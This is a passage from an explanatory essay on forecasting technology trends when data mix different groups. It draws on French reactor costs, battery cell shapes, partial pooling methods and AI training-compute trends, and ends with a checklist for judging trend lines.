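| CP1 | 9 | 1,066 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| CP2 | 5 | 1,124 | 1.29 | 1.33 |
| P4 | 4 | 1,276 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| P'4 | 6 | 1,219 | 1.40 | 1.71 |
| N4 | 2 | 1,443 | 1.65 | 2.2–2.7 |

The two sources agree fairly well up to P4 and then diverge, partly because Grubler's totals include interest during construction, while the audited figures are overnight costs, which exclude it. The CP0 reactors took an average of 63 months to build, and the N4 reactors took 126. If EDF had spent the money evenly over those periods and paid 5% interest, the increase in audited costs from CP0 to N4 would be about 90% with interest included, instead of 65%. This leaves much of the gap between the two sources unexplained.

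Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) also dispute the audit itself in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They point out that it leaves out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, which lowers the overnight total from €83 billion to €73 billion. If the missing share is the same for every reactor, the omission changes the level of the costs but not their slope. If the share is larger for later reactors, the audited slope is too low.

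### Whether costs fell within a series

Three log-linear fits to the 29 audited costs give different trends. The fits in the second and third rows use a separate level for each group and one slope common to all groups.

| Model | Change in cost per kW a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all reactors | +1.8% | +0.8% to +2.7% |
| Separate levels for the three sizes | +0.9% | −1.5% to +3.2% |
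| Separate levels for the six series | −1.6% | −5.0% to +1.9% |

The pooled line rises even though the average slope within a series is negative. This sign reversal falls short of a full Simpson's paradox, which would require costs to fall in all six series. They fell in four (CP1, CP2, P4 and N4), were flat in P'4, and rose in CP0, which has only three pairs, completed within about a year of each other.

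The fall within series is also uncertain, since its interval includes zero and, just barely, the pooled slope of 1.8%. The safest reading is that costs within a series held roughly steady while the pooled line rose. This is weaker than a full reversal but still a large composition effect, because nearly all of the measured increase came from the move to new series.

Costs fell by 1.6% a year within series, but the pooled trend rises because the average cost of each new series rose by 2.0% a year. A rise of only 0.1% a year would have been enough to reverse the sign, because differences between series make up 94% of the squared spread in dates. That share is so high because the programme lasted more than two decades, while most series lasted only a few years.

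The slopes within such short series are also hard to measure, because costs varied a lot even between reactors of the same series and year. Dampierre 1 and 2 cost 48% more per kilowatt than Gravelines 1 and 2, although EDF completed both pairs in 1980 and both belong to CP1.

Much of the apparent fall comes from expensive first pairs. In each of the three series of larger reactors, the first pair cost more than any later pair, and 14% to 31% more than the average of the later pairs. Without these three first pairs, the slope within series is only −0.2% a year. The data therefore fit a one-time cost of introducing a new design at least as well as they fit steady learning.

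#### What the published regression found

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque did not fit a time trend. Their working paper relates costs to size and three measures of experience:

ln(cost per MW) = β₀ + β₁ ln(capacity) + β₂ (reactors completed) + β₃ (reactors completed of the same size) + β₄ (reactors completed of the same series) + other terms

The other terms cover construction time and two safety indicators. Ordinary least squares couldn't separate the effects of capacity and experience, because EDF built larger reactors as it gained experience. The correlation between capacity and the total number of completed reactors was 0.87, and none of the coefficients was statistically significant.

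Escobar Rangel and Lévêque therefore used principal component regression, which combines the explanatory variables into a few weighted sums, fits the costs to those sums and converts the result back into coefficients for the original variables. In this model, each completed reactor of any kind raises the cost of the next by 1.2%, each one of the same size lowers it by 0.5%, and each one of the same series lowers it by 0.6%. They interpret the two negative coefficients as learning from standardisation.

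But another reactor in the same series adds one to each of the three counts, so its net effect is 1.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 = +0.1%, or about zero. This result matches the simpler fits, in which repeating a design offset the general rise in costs but did not clearly reduce them.

Even that evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The model keeps only two combinations of the variables, so all seven coefficients depend on two estimated numbers. A coefficient's sign can therefore come from how its variable correlates with the others. In one of the paper's ordinary regressions, which allows a separate cost level for each series, costs fall by 0.3% for each completed reactor of the same series, with a standard error of 0.7%.

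The sizes of the coefficients are also doubtful. According to the working paper, a reactor that is 1% larger costs 1.05% more per megawatt (the 2015 version gives 1.31%). Size alone would then make the 1,300 MW reactors 47% more expensive per megawatt than the 900 MW ones, but the audited difference from all causes is 19%. The working paper seems to express its coefficients in standard deviations of log cost. If so, reading them as percentages makes them all about six times too large, but doesn't change their signs or the near-zero net effect.

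### Pooling countries and demonstration reactors

A dispute about reactor costs worldwide raises the same problem on a larger scale. In 2016 Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (not the Nordhaus of the computing study) published overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors built. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent trend towards higher costs, according to the summary in the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

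In a related conference abstract, *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power*, Yip, Lovering and Nordhaus argue for a wider dataset because the usual account of reactor costs came from the United States and France. The main studies of those two countries covered only 26% of completed reactors. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell continuously. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque report a sevenfold rise between the first and last reactors in the United States, so a forecaster who looked only there would be relying on a very unusual case.

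Koomey and colleagues reply that adding reactors to the data doesn't help if they aren't relevant to the question being studied. The US data include demonstration reactors from the 1950s and early 1960s, which had capacities from tens of megawatts to a couple of hundred. They also include 600–800 MW reactors that utilities bought at fixed "turnkey" prices between 1964 and 1967. Costs fell within both groups, so including them lowers the slope of the US trend. Koomey and colleagues argue that these earlier reactors are a poor guide to the costs of 1,000 MW reactors built after 1970, which rose.

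Koomey and colleagues also object to charts that combine several countries, because each country's costs depend on its own institutions and laws. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus had already concluded that nuclear power has no single learning rate, and Koomey and colleagues quote that conclusion to argue against the combined charts.

In the other reply, *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues argue that global comparisons are the right way to measure a technology's cost trend, if costs are first adjusted for differences in wages, materials and exchange rates. So the critics disagree about pooling. South Korea shows why the adjustment matters. Its recent reactors cost around $2,000 per kilowatt, about half as much as its first one, but at the high end of the $1,000–2,000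 typical of reactors started worldwide in the 1970s. Adding its recent reactors to a trend line that starts with those older ones would tend to make the line rise, even though costs within South Korea fell.

The United States affects the pooled line differently. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024), US reactors under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones. No new US plant then began construction for about thirty years. In a dataset ordered by construction start, the country with the steepest cost increase therefore disappears after the 1970s, and a global trend can flatten even if costs don't fall in any other country.

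Both replies also criticise the use of overnight costs, which exclude interest. Gilbert and colleagues cite the original paper's figure that interest makes up, on average, 46% of the upfront cost of a US reactor. Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, answer that financing terms vary so much between countries and periods that including them would hide any trend in construction costs. They also accuse the critics of confusing rising costs over time with overruns, the difference between a project's estimated and final cost. An investor needs to count interest because they have to pay it, but an engineer who wants to know whether builders are getting better at construction has reason to leave it out and study delays separately.

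One country with reliable evidence of falling reactor costs would show that a rise isn't inevitable. South Korea may be that country, but its figures come from its own nuclear utility and were not independently audited. Even if the figures are right, Koomey and colleagues are correct that costs rose in almost every other country in the sample from the 1970s onwards. This matters more for forecasting costs in a country without South Korea's institutions.

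### Lithium-ion cells of different shapes

Unlike reactors, battery cells are made by the million in factories, and splitting them into types barely changes the price trend. Ziegler and Trancik (2020), in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, combined price records from many sources into two series, one for cells of all shapes and one for cylindrical cells only. Flat, rigid prismatic cells and soft pouch cells arrived after cylindrical cells and cost more on average for the same energy capacity, so their arrival should make prices for all cells fall more slowly than prices for cylindrical ones.

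| 1992–2016 | All shapes | Cylindrical only |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in real price per kWh of capacity, a year | 13.1% | 13.3% |
| Growth in the number of cells sold a year | 4.1 OOM | 3.5 OOM |
| Learning rate | 20.4% | 24.0% |

The annual rates of decline differ in the expected direction, but only by a tiny amount. Over 24 years the difference adds up to about 6%, while both prices fell by more than 95%. A forecaster extrapolating price over time could use either series.

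The gap is larger for the learning rate, which is the percentage fall in price each time the cumulative number of cells doubles. Ziegler and Trancik fit a line to log price against log cumulative market size. If its slope is *a*, the learning rate is 1 − 2ᵃ.

Prices of cylindrical cells fell at nearly the same pace as those of all cells, but over fewer doublings of the market, so they fell more per doubling. A rough calculation from the table shows that this is enough to explain the gap in learning rates. For all cells, a fall of 13.1% a year for 24 years is 1.46 OOM. Dividing by market growth of 4.1 OOM gives a slope of −0.36 and a learning rate of 21.9%. The same steps give 25.5% for cylindrical cells. Both rates are about 1.5 percentage points too high because the calculation uses annual sales and only the total change over the period. The gap between them, 3.6 points, still matches the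 published one.

Ziegler and Trancik also compared the price of cylindrical cells with the market for all cells and got a learning rate of 21.7%. So the choice of market accounts for 2.3 of the 3.6 percentage points between the cylindrical rate of 24.0% and the all-cell rate of 20.4%, and the choice of prices accounts for the other 1.3. If the market for all cells grows tenfold, the all-cell rate gives a forecast price of 47% of the original, while mistakenly using the cylindrical rate gives 40%.

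It may be wrong to measure experience separately for cylindrical cells. Ziegler and Trancik didn't split patents by shape, because many inventions work in any cell. If manufacturers of cylindrical cells also learn from the production of pouch cells, the size of the cylindrical market understates their experience, and 24.0% overstates how much they learn from each doubling of experience.

Cell shape is also a small source of disagreement compared with the choice of data. Across the price records used in earlier studies of learning rates, prices fall by between 8.8% and 29% a year, and simple extrapolations reach $75 per kilowatt-hour at dates between 2009 and 2027. Grouping cells by use may be more useful than grouping them by shape, since Japanese government data show that prices of cells for cars fell considerably faster between 2012 and 2015 than prices in most other series.

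### When controlling for size removes a real cost

The increase in French reactor costs was real, since EDF paid the higher costs, but it shrinks or disappears once one allows for reactor size or series.

According to Grubler, EDF moved from 900 to 1,300 MW reactors mainly because it expected economies of scale to counter rising costs. Instead, construction sites became more complex, building took longer and the new designs needed technical fixes. Reactor size is therefore more like the blood pressure in Pearl's example, which the drug changes, than like the patients' sex. Holding size constant removes part of the effect of the programme's decisions.

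This applies even more strongly to the series. Marcel Boiteux, who ran EDF for much of the programme, recalled that when an engineer had a good idea, EDF filed it for the next series and changed nothing in the current one. That policy kept each series standardised, but design changes, and any costs they added, were introduced together at the start of the next series. Comparing reactors only within the same series therefore leaves out those costs.

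It is still the right comparison for some decisions. A utility choosing between repeating its last design and building a new one needs to know that repeating a design kept costs roughly steady, and that the first pair of reactors of a new design was often expensive. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reasonably recommend limiting the number of designs. But the data can't show that costs would have stayed level if EDF had built 900 MW reactors for thirty years, because it never did.

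The pooled line is the better of the two for forecasting the cost of the next design, although it can also be too low. Extended to 2025, the line through the 29 pairs reaches about €2,250 per kilowatt in 2010 prices. In 2011 the estimate for the first French reactor of the next design, the EPR at Flamanville, was already about €3,650. President Macron has since called for six reactors of a revised design, the EPR2, with an option for eight more, according to ITIF's *Lessons From France's Nuclear Program* (2025). Experience within earlier series may help predict how the cost of the sixth EPR2 will compare with that of the first, but it gives no basis for predicting what the first will cost.

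## Choosing a model and forecasting from the groups

A forecaster who knows which groups matter must still decide how much the forecast for one group should depend on data from the others. Fitting a single line to all the data ignores the differences between groups, but fitting a separate line to each group may leave some with too few systems to forecast from.

### Six ways to fit a trend

In the table, *y* is the logarithm of the quantity, *t* is the date and *k* stands for the group.

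| Model | Equation | Data it needs | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | *y* = *a* + *bt* | A dozen or more systems in total | The mix stops changing as it did before |
| Common slope, separate levels | *y* = *a*ₖ + *bt* | Two or more dates in most groups | The groups grow at different rates |
| Separate lines | *y* = *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*t* | Many systems over many years in every group | Short records give wild slopes |
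| Partial pooling | *y* = *a*ₖ + *b*ₖ*t*, where the slopes *b*ₖ follow a normal distribution | Several groups, preferably more than five | It pulls a truly unusual group towards the rest |
| Quantile regression | 90th percentile of *y* = *a* + *bt* | Many systems a year | Extra small systems lower the line |
| Running top *N* | *y* = *a* + *bt*, for systems among the *N* largest at release | A nearly complete record of the largest systems | A few outliers or bad estimates dominate |

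Separate lines look like the cautious choice, but their forecasts can be extremely imprecise. For a group of *n* systems with scatter *σ*, average date *T* and squared spread of dates *W*, the standard error of a forecast for one new system at date *t* is

*σ* √(1 + 1/*n* + (*t* − *T*)²/*W*)

Each of the earlier groups of seven systems had a squared spread of 28. With a scatter of 1.2 orders of magnitude (OOM), a forecast five years after a group's last system has a standard error of 2.2 OOM. If two such groups share a slope, the squared spread *W* in the last term doubles to 56 and the standard error falls to 1.8 OOM. Even if the line were known perfectly, the standard error would still be 1.2 OOM, because individual systems scatter around the line. A common slope is therefore often better for small groups, even if their true slopes differ a little. A group with only one system still gets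 its own level in this model, but it adds nothing to the estimate of the slope.

The last two models in the table are for forecasts of the largest systems. Quantile regression fits a line with a chosen share of the systems below it. For the 90th percentile, it minimises the sum of the vertical distances to the line, counting each distance above the line nine times as heavily as a distance below it. This doesn't require deciding which systems are "large", but the 90th-percentile slope is less precise than the least-squares slope. With normally distributed residuals, its standard error is about 1.7 times as large, so it needs about three times as many systems for the same precision.

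Quantile regression can also make a composition effect larger. Suppose large systems lie 2 OOM above small ones, with little scatter inside either group, and their share rises from 5% to 20%. The change in mix raises the average by 0.3 OOM but the 90th percentile by 2 OOM, because that percentile moves from the small group to the large one.

Adding more models from the same population to a database can raise a running top 10 but doesn't change the 90th percentile. Adding extra small models lowers the 90th percentile but doesn't affect the top 10. A forecaster who can't tell how a database's coverage has changed can fit a trend to each and check whether the slopes are similar.

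### Partial pooling

Partial pooling treats the groups' true slopes as draws from a normal distribution with mean *b̄* and standard deviation *τ*. If a group's own data give a slope *b*ₖ with standard error *s*ₖ, the best estimate of its true slope is

*w*ₖ*b*ₖ + (1 − *w*ₖ)*b̄*, where *w*ₖ = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*ₖ²)

A precisely measured group mostly keeps its own slope, while a noisy group's slope moves most of the way to the average. Every group gets the common slope if *τ* is zero and keeps its own if *τ* is very large. A full hierarchical model estimates *b̄*, *τ* and all the lines together, but the formula is enough when working in a spreadsheet.

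In Epoch AI's 2024 figures, training compute for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models, a small and noisy group, grew 10.9-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 4.0 to 62.6. Compute for Google DeepMind's top models, a much larger group, grew 4.9-fold a year, with an interval of 3.8 to 6.1. Dividing the width of each interval in OOM by 3.29 gives a rough standard error. Suppose that *τ* is 0.1 and that the average slope is 0.72 OOM a year, which is equivalent to the 5.3-fold growth of the running top 10.

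| | GPT series | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Own slope (OOM a year) | 1.04 | 0.69 |
| Standard error | 0.36 | 0.062 |
| Weight on own slope | 7% | 72% |
| Slope after partial pooling | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Growth factor a year, before and after | 10.9 → 5.5 | 4.9 → 5.0 |

Partial pooling hardly changes Google DeepMind's rate but halves the GPT rate. Over five years, forecasts from the original and halved GPT rates differ by a factor of 30. Epoch AI set the GPT trend aside as too noisy, while partial pooling keeps the five GPT models but gives them little weight.

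The result for the small group depends heavily on *τ*. With *τ* at 0.3 instead of 0.1, the GPT series keeps 41% of the weight on its own slope and grows 7.1-fold a year, while Google DeepMind stays at 4.9. An estimate of *τ*² is the variance of the measured slopes minus the average of their squared standard errors. For OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta AI, the variance is about 0.007 and the average squared standard error is about 0.016, so the estimate is negative and is usually set to zero. The three companies' rates therefore differ by no more than chance would produce. But three groups are too few to show that *τ* is zero, so it is better to report the forecast for several values of *τ*.

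Charles Stein discovered in 1955 that a combined method of this kind can have a lower total squared error on average than separate estimates when there are three or more quantities to estimate, whatever their true values are. The error for any one group can still be higher, so a forecaster who cares only about the fastest-growing group may do worse by pulling its estimate towards the rest, especially if it is growing fast for a known reason, such as a much larger budget.

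The same formula explains why lists of the largest models tend to overstate their training compute. AI companies usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家, so the lists rely on outside estimates, and a model is more likely to make the list if its estimate is too high. If true log compute among the leading models has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, then on average about a quarter of a model's apparent lead over the others is error (0.09/0.34).

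### What to borrow from other technologies

Partial pooling shares information about slopes across groups. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) instead shared information about forecast errors, which makes sense when technologies improve at very different rates. In their data, transistor costs fell about 40% a year and milk production costs about 2%, so an average of the two slopes would be useless for forecasting either.

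They modelled the log of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed amount *μ* plus a random shock with standard deviation *K*, and the shocks accumulate. The forecast starts from the latest cost, not from a fitted line, and adds the average past change for each year ahead. With *m* past yearly changes, the squared error of a forecast *h* years ahead should average

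*K*² × (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

where *K* is now the value estimated from those *m* changes. The term *h* comes from future shocks, and *h*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift. Dividing each forecast error by its technology's *K* puts beer, solar panels and computer memory on one scale, so their errors can share a single distribution even though their slopes can't.

Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies by making forecasts from past dates, each using only the previous six years of costs. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large as predicted. Yearly changes in cost tend to resemble those in neighbouring years, so errors accumulate faster than they would if the shocks were independent. Adding a parameter of 0.63 for this correlation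 made the predicted errors match the observed ones.

They used that one value for every technology, although they expected the true values to differ. Most records were too short to estimate a separate value, and a slightly wrong shared value gave better forecasts than many noisy ones. For solar panels, they combined the shared correlation with the technology's own drift of −0.10 and *K* of 0.15, which gave about a 5% chance that panels in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013. Without the shared correlation, the chance is a little over 1%. Using data from other technologies made the forecast range about a third wider but didn't change the central forecast.

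*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) ran a similar comparison and found that forecasts based on cumulative production were only slightly more accurate than forecasts based on time. When one method made a large error, the other usually did too.

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose about 14% a year in their data. They chose which to drop using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had. Their error distribution therefore fits technologies that kept improving, and a forecast that borrows it probably understates the risk that progress stops.

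A random walk doesn't remove composition effects either. In the earlier example of small systems from 2012 to 2018 and large ones from 2016 to 2022, log compute rises from 18 in the first year to 25 in the last. A random walk fitted to the yearly averages therefore drifts up by 0.7 OOM a year, although each kind of system grew by only 0.5. Its 2027 forecast for the large systems is 10 times too high, while the pooled line's is 32 times too high. The random walk is closer mainly because it starts from the latest system.

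#### When pooling unlike slopes gives the wrong answer

Pesaran and Smith (1995), in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels*, compared four ways to estimate an average slope across groups: pooling all the data, adding the groups up into one series, fitting each group separately and averaging the slopes, and comparing the groups' averages. In a static model, which doesn't use past values of *y*, all four are unbiased if the slopes differ at random. In a dynamic model, which uses last year's value to predict this year's, pooling and adding up can be highly misleading, and more data doesn't fix this. They illustrated the problem with labour demand in 38 British industries over 30 years.

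Suppose that one kind of system grows by an average of 0.3 OOM a year and another by 0.7, with random yearly shocks that have a standard deviation of 0.2. Within each kind, one year's growth doesn't help predict the next year's. But in the pooled data, high growth usually comes from the fast kind, which tends to grow fast again, so half of any departure from the pooled average of 0.5 seems to carry over to the next year. If the slow kind grows by 0.7 in one lucky year, the pooled model predicts 0.6 for the next year, although the right forecast is still 0.3.

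The warning applies to forcing different slopes into one equation. It doesn't rule out fitting them separately and averaging the results, which econometricians call the mean group estimator. Pesaran and Yang (2023) point out in *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels* that this estimator also works when the slopes are related to the explanatory variable, while a model with a common slope and separate levels is biased in that case. For trend lines, this bias arises when the kinds of system with smaller slopes have longer records, as in the earlier example, where the pooled slope was 0.35 OOM a year and the plain average, or mean group estimate, was 0.5.

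The mean group estimator needs enough data in every group. A slope fitted through two or three systems can take almost any value, and one extreme slope can badly distort the average. Pesaran and Yang therefore shrink the estimates most likely to be erratic before averaging. *Pooled mean group estimation of dynamic heterogeneous panels* (Pesaran, Shin and Smith, 1999) proposes an intermediate method, in which the groups share long-run relationships but can differ in short-run behaviour and scatter.

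An average over kinds of system is rarely the forecast people want, because it gives a minor kind as much weight as a dominant one. It is more useful as the *b̄* in partial pooling, or as a first guess for a new kind with no data yet.

### Forecasting an average when the mix is still changing

To forecast the typical system, one can project each group's line and each group's share separately, then combine them:

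average log value = *s*₁ × (forecast for group 1) + *s*₂ × (forecast for group 2) + …

where *s* is a group's expected share of the systems. Shares have to stay between 0 and 100%, so it is safer to extrapolate the odds than the share. Take the earlier database in which large systems rose from 20% to 60% of the total between 2018 and 2022. Both kinds grew by 0.5 OOM a year, the gap between them was 2 OOM, and the pooled slope was 0.7.

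The odds that a system is large rose sixfold in four years, from 0.25 to 1.5. If they keep growing at that rate, large systems will make up 93% of the data in 2027. The average would then rise by 3.17 orders of magnitude, with 2.5 from growth within the groups and 0.67 from the change in mix. Extending the pooled line gives a rise of 3.5, or about twice as much compute, but this would require large systems to make up 110% of the data.

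Growth in the computing power of hardware shipments can similarly be split into growth in the number of chips and growth in the power per chip. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while their total computing power doubled. Computing power per chip therefore rose by about 21%, because the shipments shifted towards more powerful chips. A forecaster should project the two separately, since the gain from this shift ends once the newer chips have replaced the older ones.

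### Forecasting a total made of segments

Totals behave differently from averages of logarithms, because large segments count for more. Let *w*ₖ be segment *k*'s share of the total and *r*ₖ its continuous growth rate. The total's growth rate is

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

A segment that grows faster than the total gains share, and its share changes at the rate *w*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *r*). If each segment's rate stays constant, the total's growth rate therefore rises at the speed

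Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *r*) = Σ *w*ₖ(*r*ₖ − *r*)²

The right-hand side is the variance of the segments' growth rates, weighted by their shares. This variance is positive whenever the rates differ, so the total's growth rate rises even if each segment's rate is constant. The biologist Ronald Fisher derived a similar result in 1930 for the effect of natural selection on a population.

For whole years, the total's growth factor *G* is the average of the segments' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. *G* rises each year by the variance of the segments' growth factors divided by *G*. If one segment has 90% of the total and grows 1.3-fold a year, while another has 10% and grows 2.5-fold, *G* in the first year is 0.9 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.42.

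| Year | Fast segment's share at start | Growth of the total during the year | Total at end (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 42% | 142 |
| 2 | 18% | 51% | 215 |
| 3 | 29% | 65% | 354 |
| 4 | 44% | 83% | 648 |
| 5 | 60% | 102% | 1,311 |

The acceleration is strongest when the segments are about equal in size, and it fades as the fast segment takes over. Growth reaches 147% in year ten and cannot exceed 150%. A log-linear fit to the first five years gives growth of 67% a year. Its forecast for year ten is too low by a factor of 6.7 because the mix keeps shifting toward the fast segment after year five. This error is in the opposite direction from the one in the example of small and large systems, where the pooled line was too high because it extrapolated a change in mix that didn't continue.

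Adding up the segments works only if they don't compete for the same limited supply. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and these companies' compute has been growing faster than the total. Suppose they started with 25% and their compute grew 4-fold a year, roughly the pace of Anthropic's compute spending. Suppose also that the world total grew 2.5-fold a year, the growth rate Epoch AI finds for the computing power of newly sold AI chips. The companies' share would then pass 100% in about three years.

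Long before that, the companies would have to slow down or chip production would have to speed up. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* makes this argument about the years ahead, when growth at the top laboratories will depend more directly on total production. In that case it is better to forecast the total from chip supply and then divide it among the segments, as Kumar and Manning did with training compute.

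### Testing the lines on GPT-3's successors

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis includes a test of what a forecaster would have predicted with data up to June 2020, just after OpenAI released GPT-3. At that point, training compute had grown 3.2-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 3.8) for notable models and 6.9-fold a year (5.9 to 8.0) for frontier models, the ten largest at any date. The table extends both rates from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP and adds OpenAI's 2018 trend, a doubling every 3.4 months. The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run.

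| Model | Estimated FLOP | Notable models' rate | Frontier rate | OpenAI's 2018 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023) | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁷ | 8 × 10²⁸ |

For GPT-4, the forecast from the slower rate is too low by a factor of 2.6, and the forecast from the frontier rate is too high by a factor of 3.3. By Grok 4, these errors have grown to factors of about 4 and 12. The frontier models were the right population for this question, but their trend line gave the larger error because their growth began to slow around 2018 and the line averaged in the faster years before that.

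GPT-4's estimated compute falls between the ranges that the two confidence intervals imply for March 2023. The notable models' rate gives 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the upper end of its interval, and the frontier rate gives 4.3 × 10²⁵ at the lower end of its interval. Each interval measures how precisely the data determine one line, but not the uncertainty about which line to use or whether it will continue.

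A forecaster who used the geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7-fold a year, would have come within a factor of 1.7 for all three models. That was partly luck, since the true rate could have fallen outside the range of the two rates. But the result supports combining plausible trend lines instead of relying on one.

The starting point affected the forecast more than the slope did. Applying the 3.2-fold rate to the typical model of mid-2020, at about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have given a forecast of 4 × 10²² FLOP for March 2023, about 500 times too low for GPT-4. Even a pooled slope can give a tolerable forecast of the largest run if the line starts from the largest run at the time.

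Epoch AI also shows that growth of 4-fold to 5-fold a year from GPT-3 fits GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra well. This is weaker evidence, because Epoch AI estimated those rates from data that included both models. Grok 4 is a fairer test, since it came out a year after the analysis. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the record grew 4.3-fold a year, within Epoch AI's range.

### Following a trend until it becomes impossible

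A forecaster can also reject a trend line by working out what it would require. Lohn and Musser (2022) did this with the 3.4-month doubling time. Their report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *AI and Compute*, shares its title with OpenAI's analysis. They extended the trend and priced the compute at Google's cloud rates, about $450 for a petaFLOPS-day (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP).

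| The largest training run would cost as much as | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory ($3.5 billion) | October 2022 |
| The search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme at its share of GDP ($450 billion) | October 2024 |
| The entire US economy | June 2026 |

Cheaper computing would extend the trend only slightly. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, the last date would move to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, to May 2027. The trend is so steep that halving the price of compute would delay the date by only 3.4 months, so the conclusion depends little on the assumptions. Chip supply gave a similar limit, because by the end of 2025 one training run would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If the chip count were wrong by a factor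 of ten, that date would move by only a year.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaFLOPS-days, while the trend line implied 20,000 for the largest model at the time of GPT-3's release.

They were right about that line. The line reached just over a million petaFLOPS-days, or about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by the end of 2021. Two years later, Gemini Ultra used less than that. In July 2025, Grok 4 was about a thousand times below the line. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent about $10 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in the three months after June 2026, a tiny fraction of the US economy.

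But ruling out one growth rate doesn't show which rate will replace it. Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to slow rather than stop, and thought future progress would depend far more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on massive increases in compute. They advised policymakers to prioritise talent over computing power. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later described compute for the largest models as growing more slowly in the 2020s, and demand for those models as apparently slowing. Growth did slow, from more than tenfold a year to between fourfold and fivefold. At that pace, the largest training run still became more than 1,000 times larger in the five years after GPT-3, which doesn't suggest a turn away from scale.

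Lohn and Musser's point about algorithms has held up better. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that many recent gains in capability came from better algorithms and not just from more compute. Lohn and Musser were right that the old trend could not be sustained and partly right that algorithms would matter next, but they underestimated how far a slower trend could go.

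The same kind of test is less informative for slower trends. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs would not rise from the outside estimate of $4.6 million for GPT-3 to the size of the US economy until about the end of 2032. Something else will probably slow growth before then. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points to construction time. A company investing up to $1 billion can buy chips in about half a year, but a project of $10 billion to $30 billion may need a very large data centre or power plant, which takes two to three years to build. An argument of this kind can give some idea of when a trend will bend, which past data alone can't do.

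### A checklist for trend lines

The same four checks help when reporting a trend and when judging someone else's. Here we apply them to a trend in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). According to the report, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5-fold a year, and if this continued until 2030, such models could use roughly 3,000 times more compute than now.

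1. **Population.** State which systems the forecast is about, how they got into the data, and whether the line starts from those systems. The safety report's figure is about the models with the most compute, so it isn't a forecast for typical models, or necessarily for the most capable ones.
2. **Group slopes.** Give the slope, interval, number of systems and range of dates for each group, along with any test of whether the slopes differ. Epoch AI's 90% interval for frontier language models since 2020 is 4-fold to 6-fold a year.
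3. **Mix over time.** Show each group's share of the data in each year, and say whether it changed because of the technology or because of the record-keeping. A forecast to 2030, for example, shouldn't count on the extra growth that language models had while they were catching up with other kinds of system.
4. **Forecast under each line.** Calculate the answer for every plausible slope, at the date that matters. Five years of growth at 4-fold, 5-fold and 6-fold a year gives increases of about 1,000, 3,000 and 8,000 times. At 1.6-fold a year, the most that Anthropic's disclosure implies for most of its 2026 models since GPT-4, the increase is only about tenfold.
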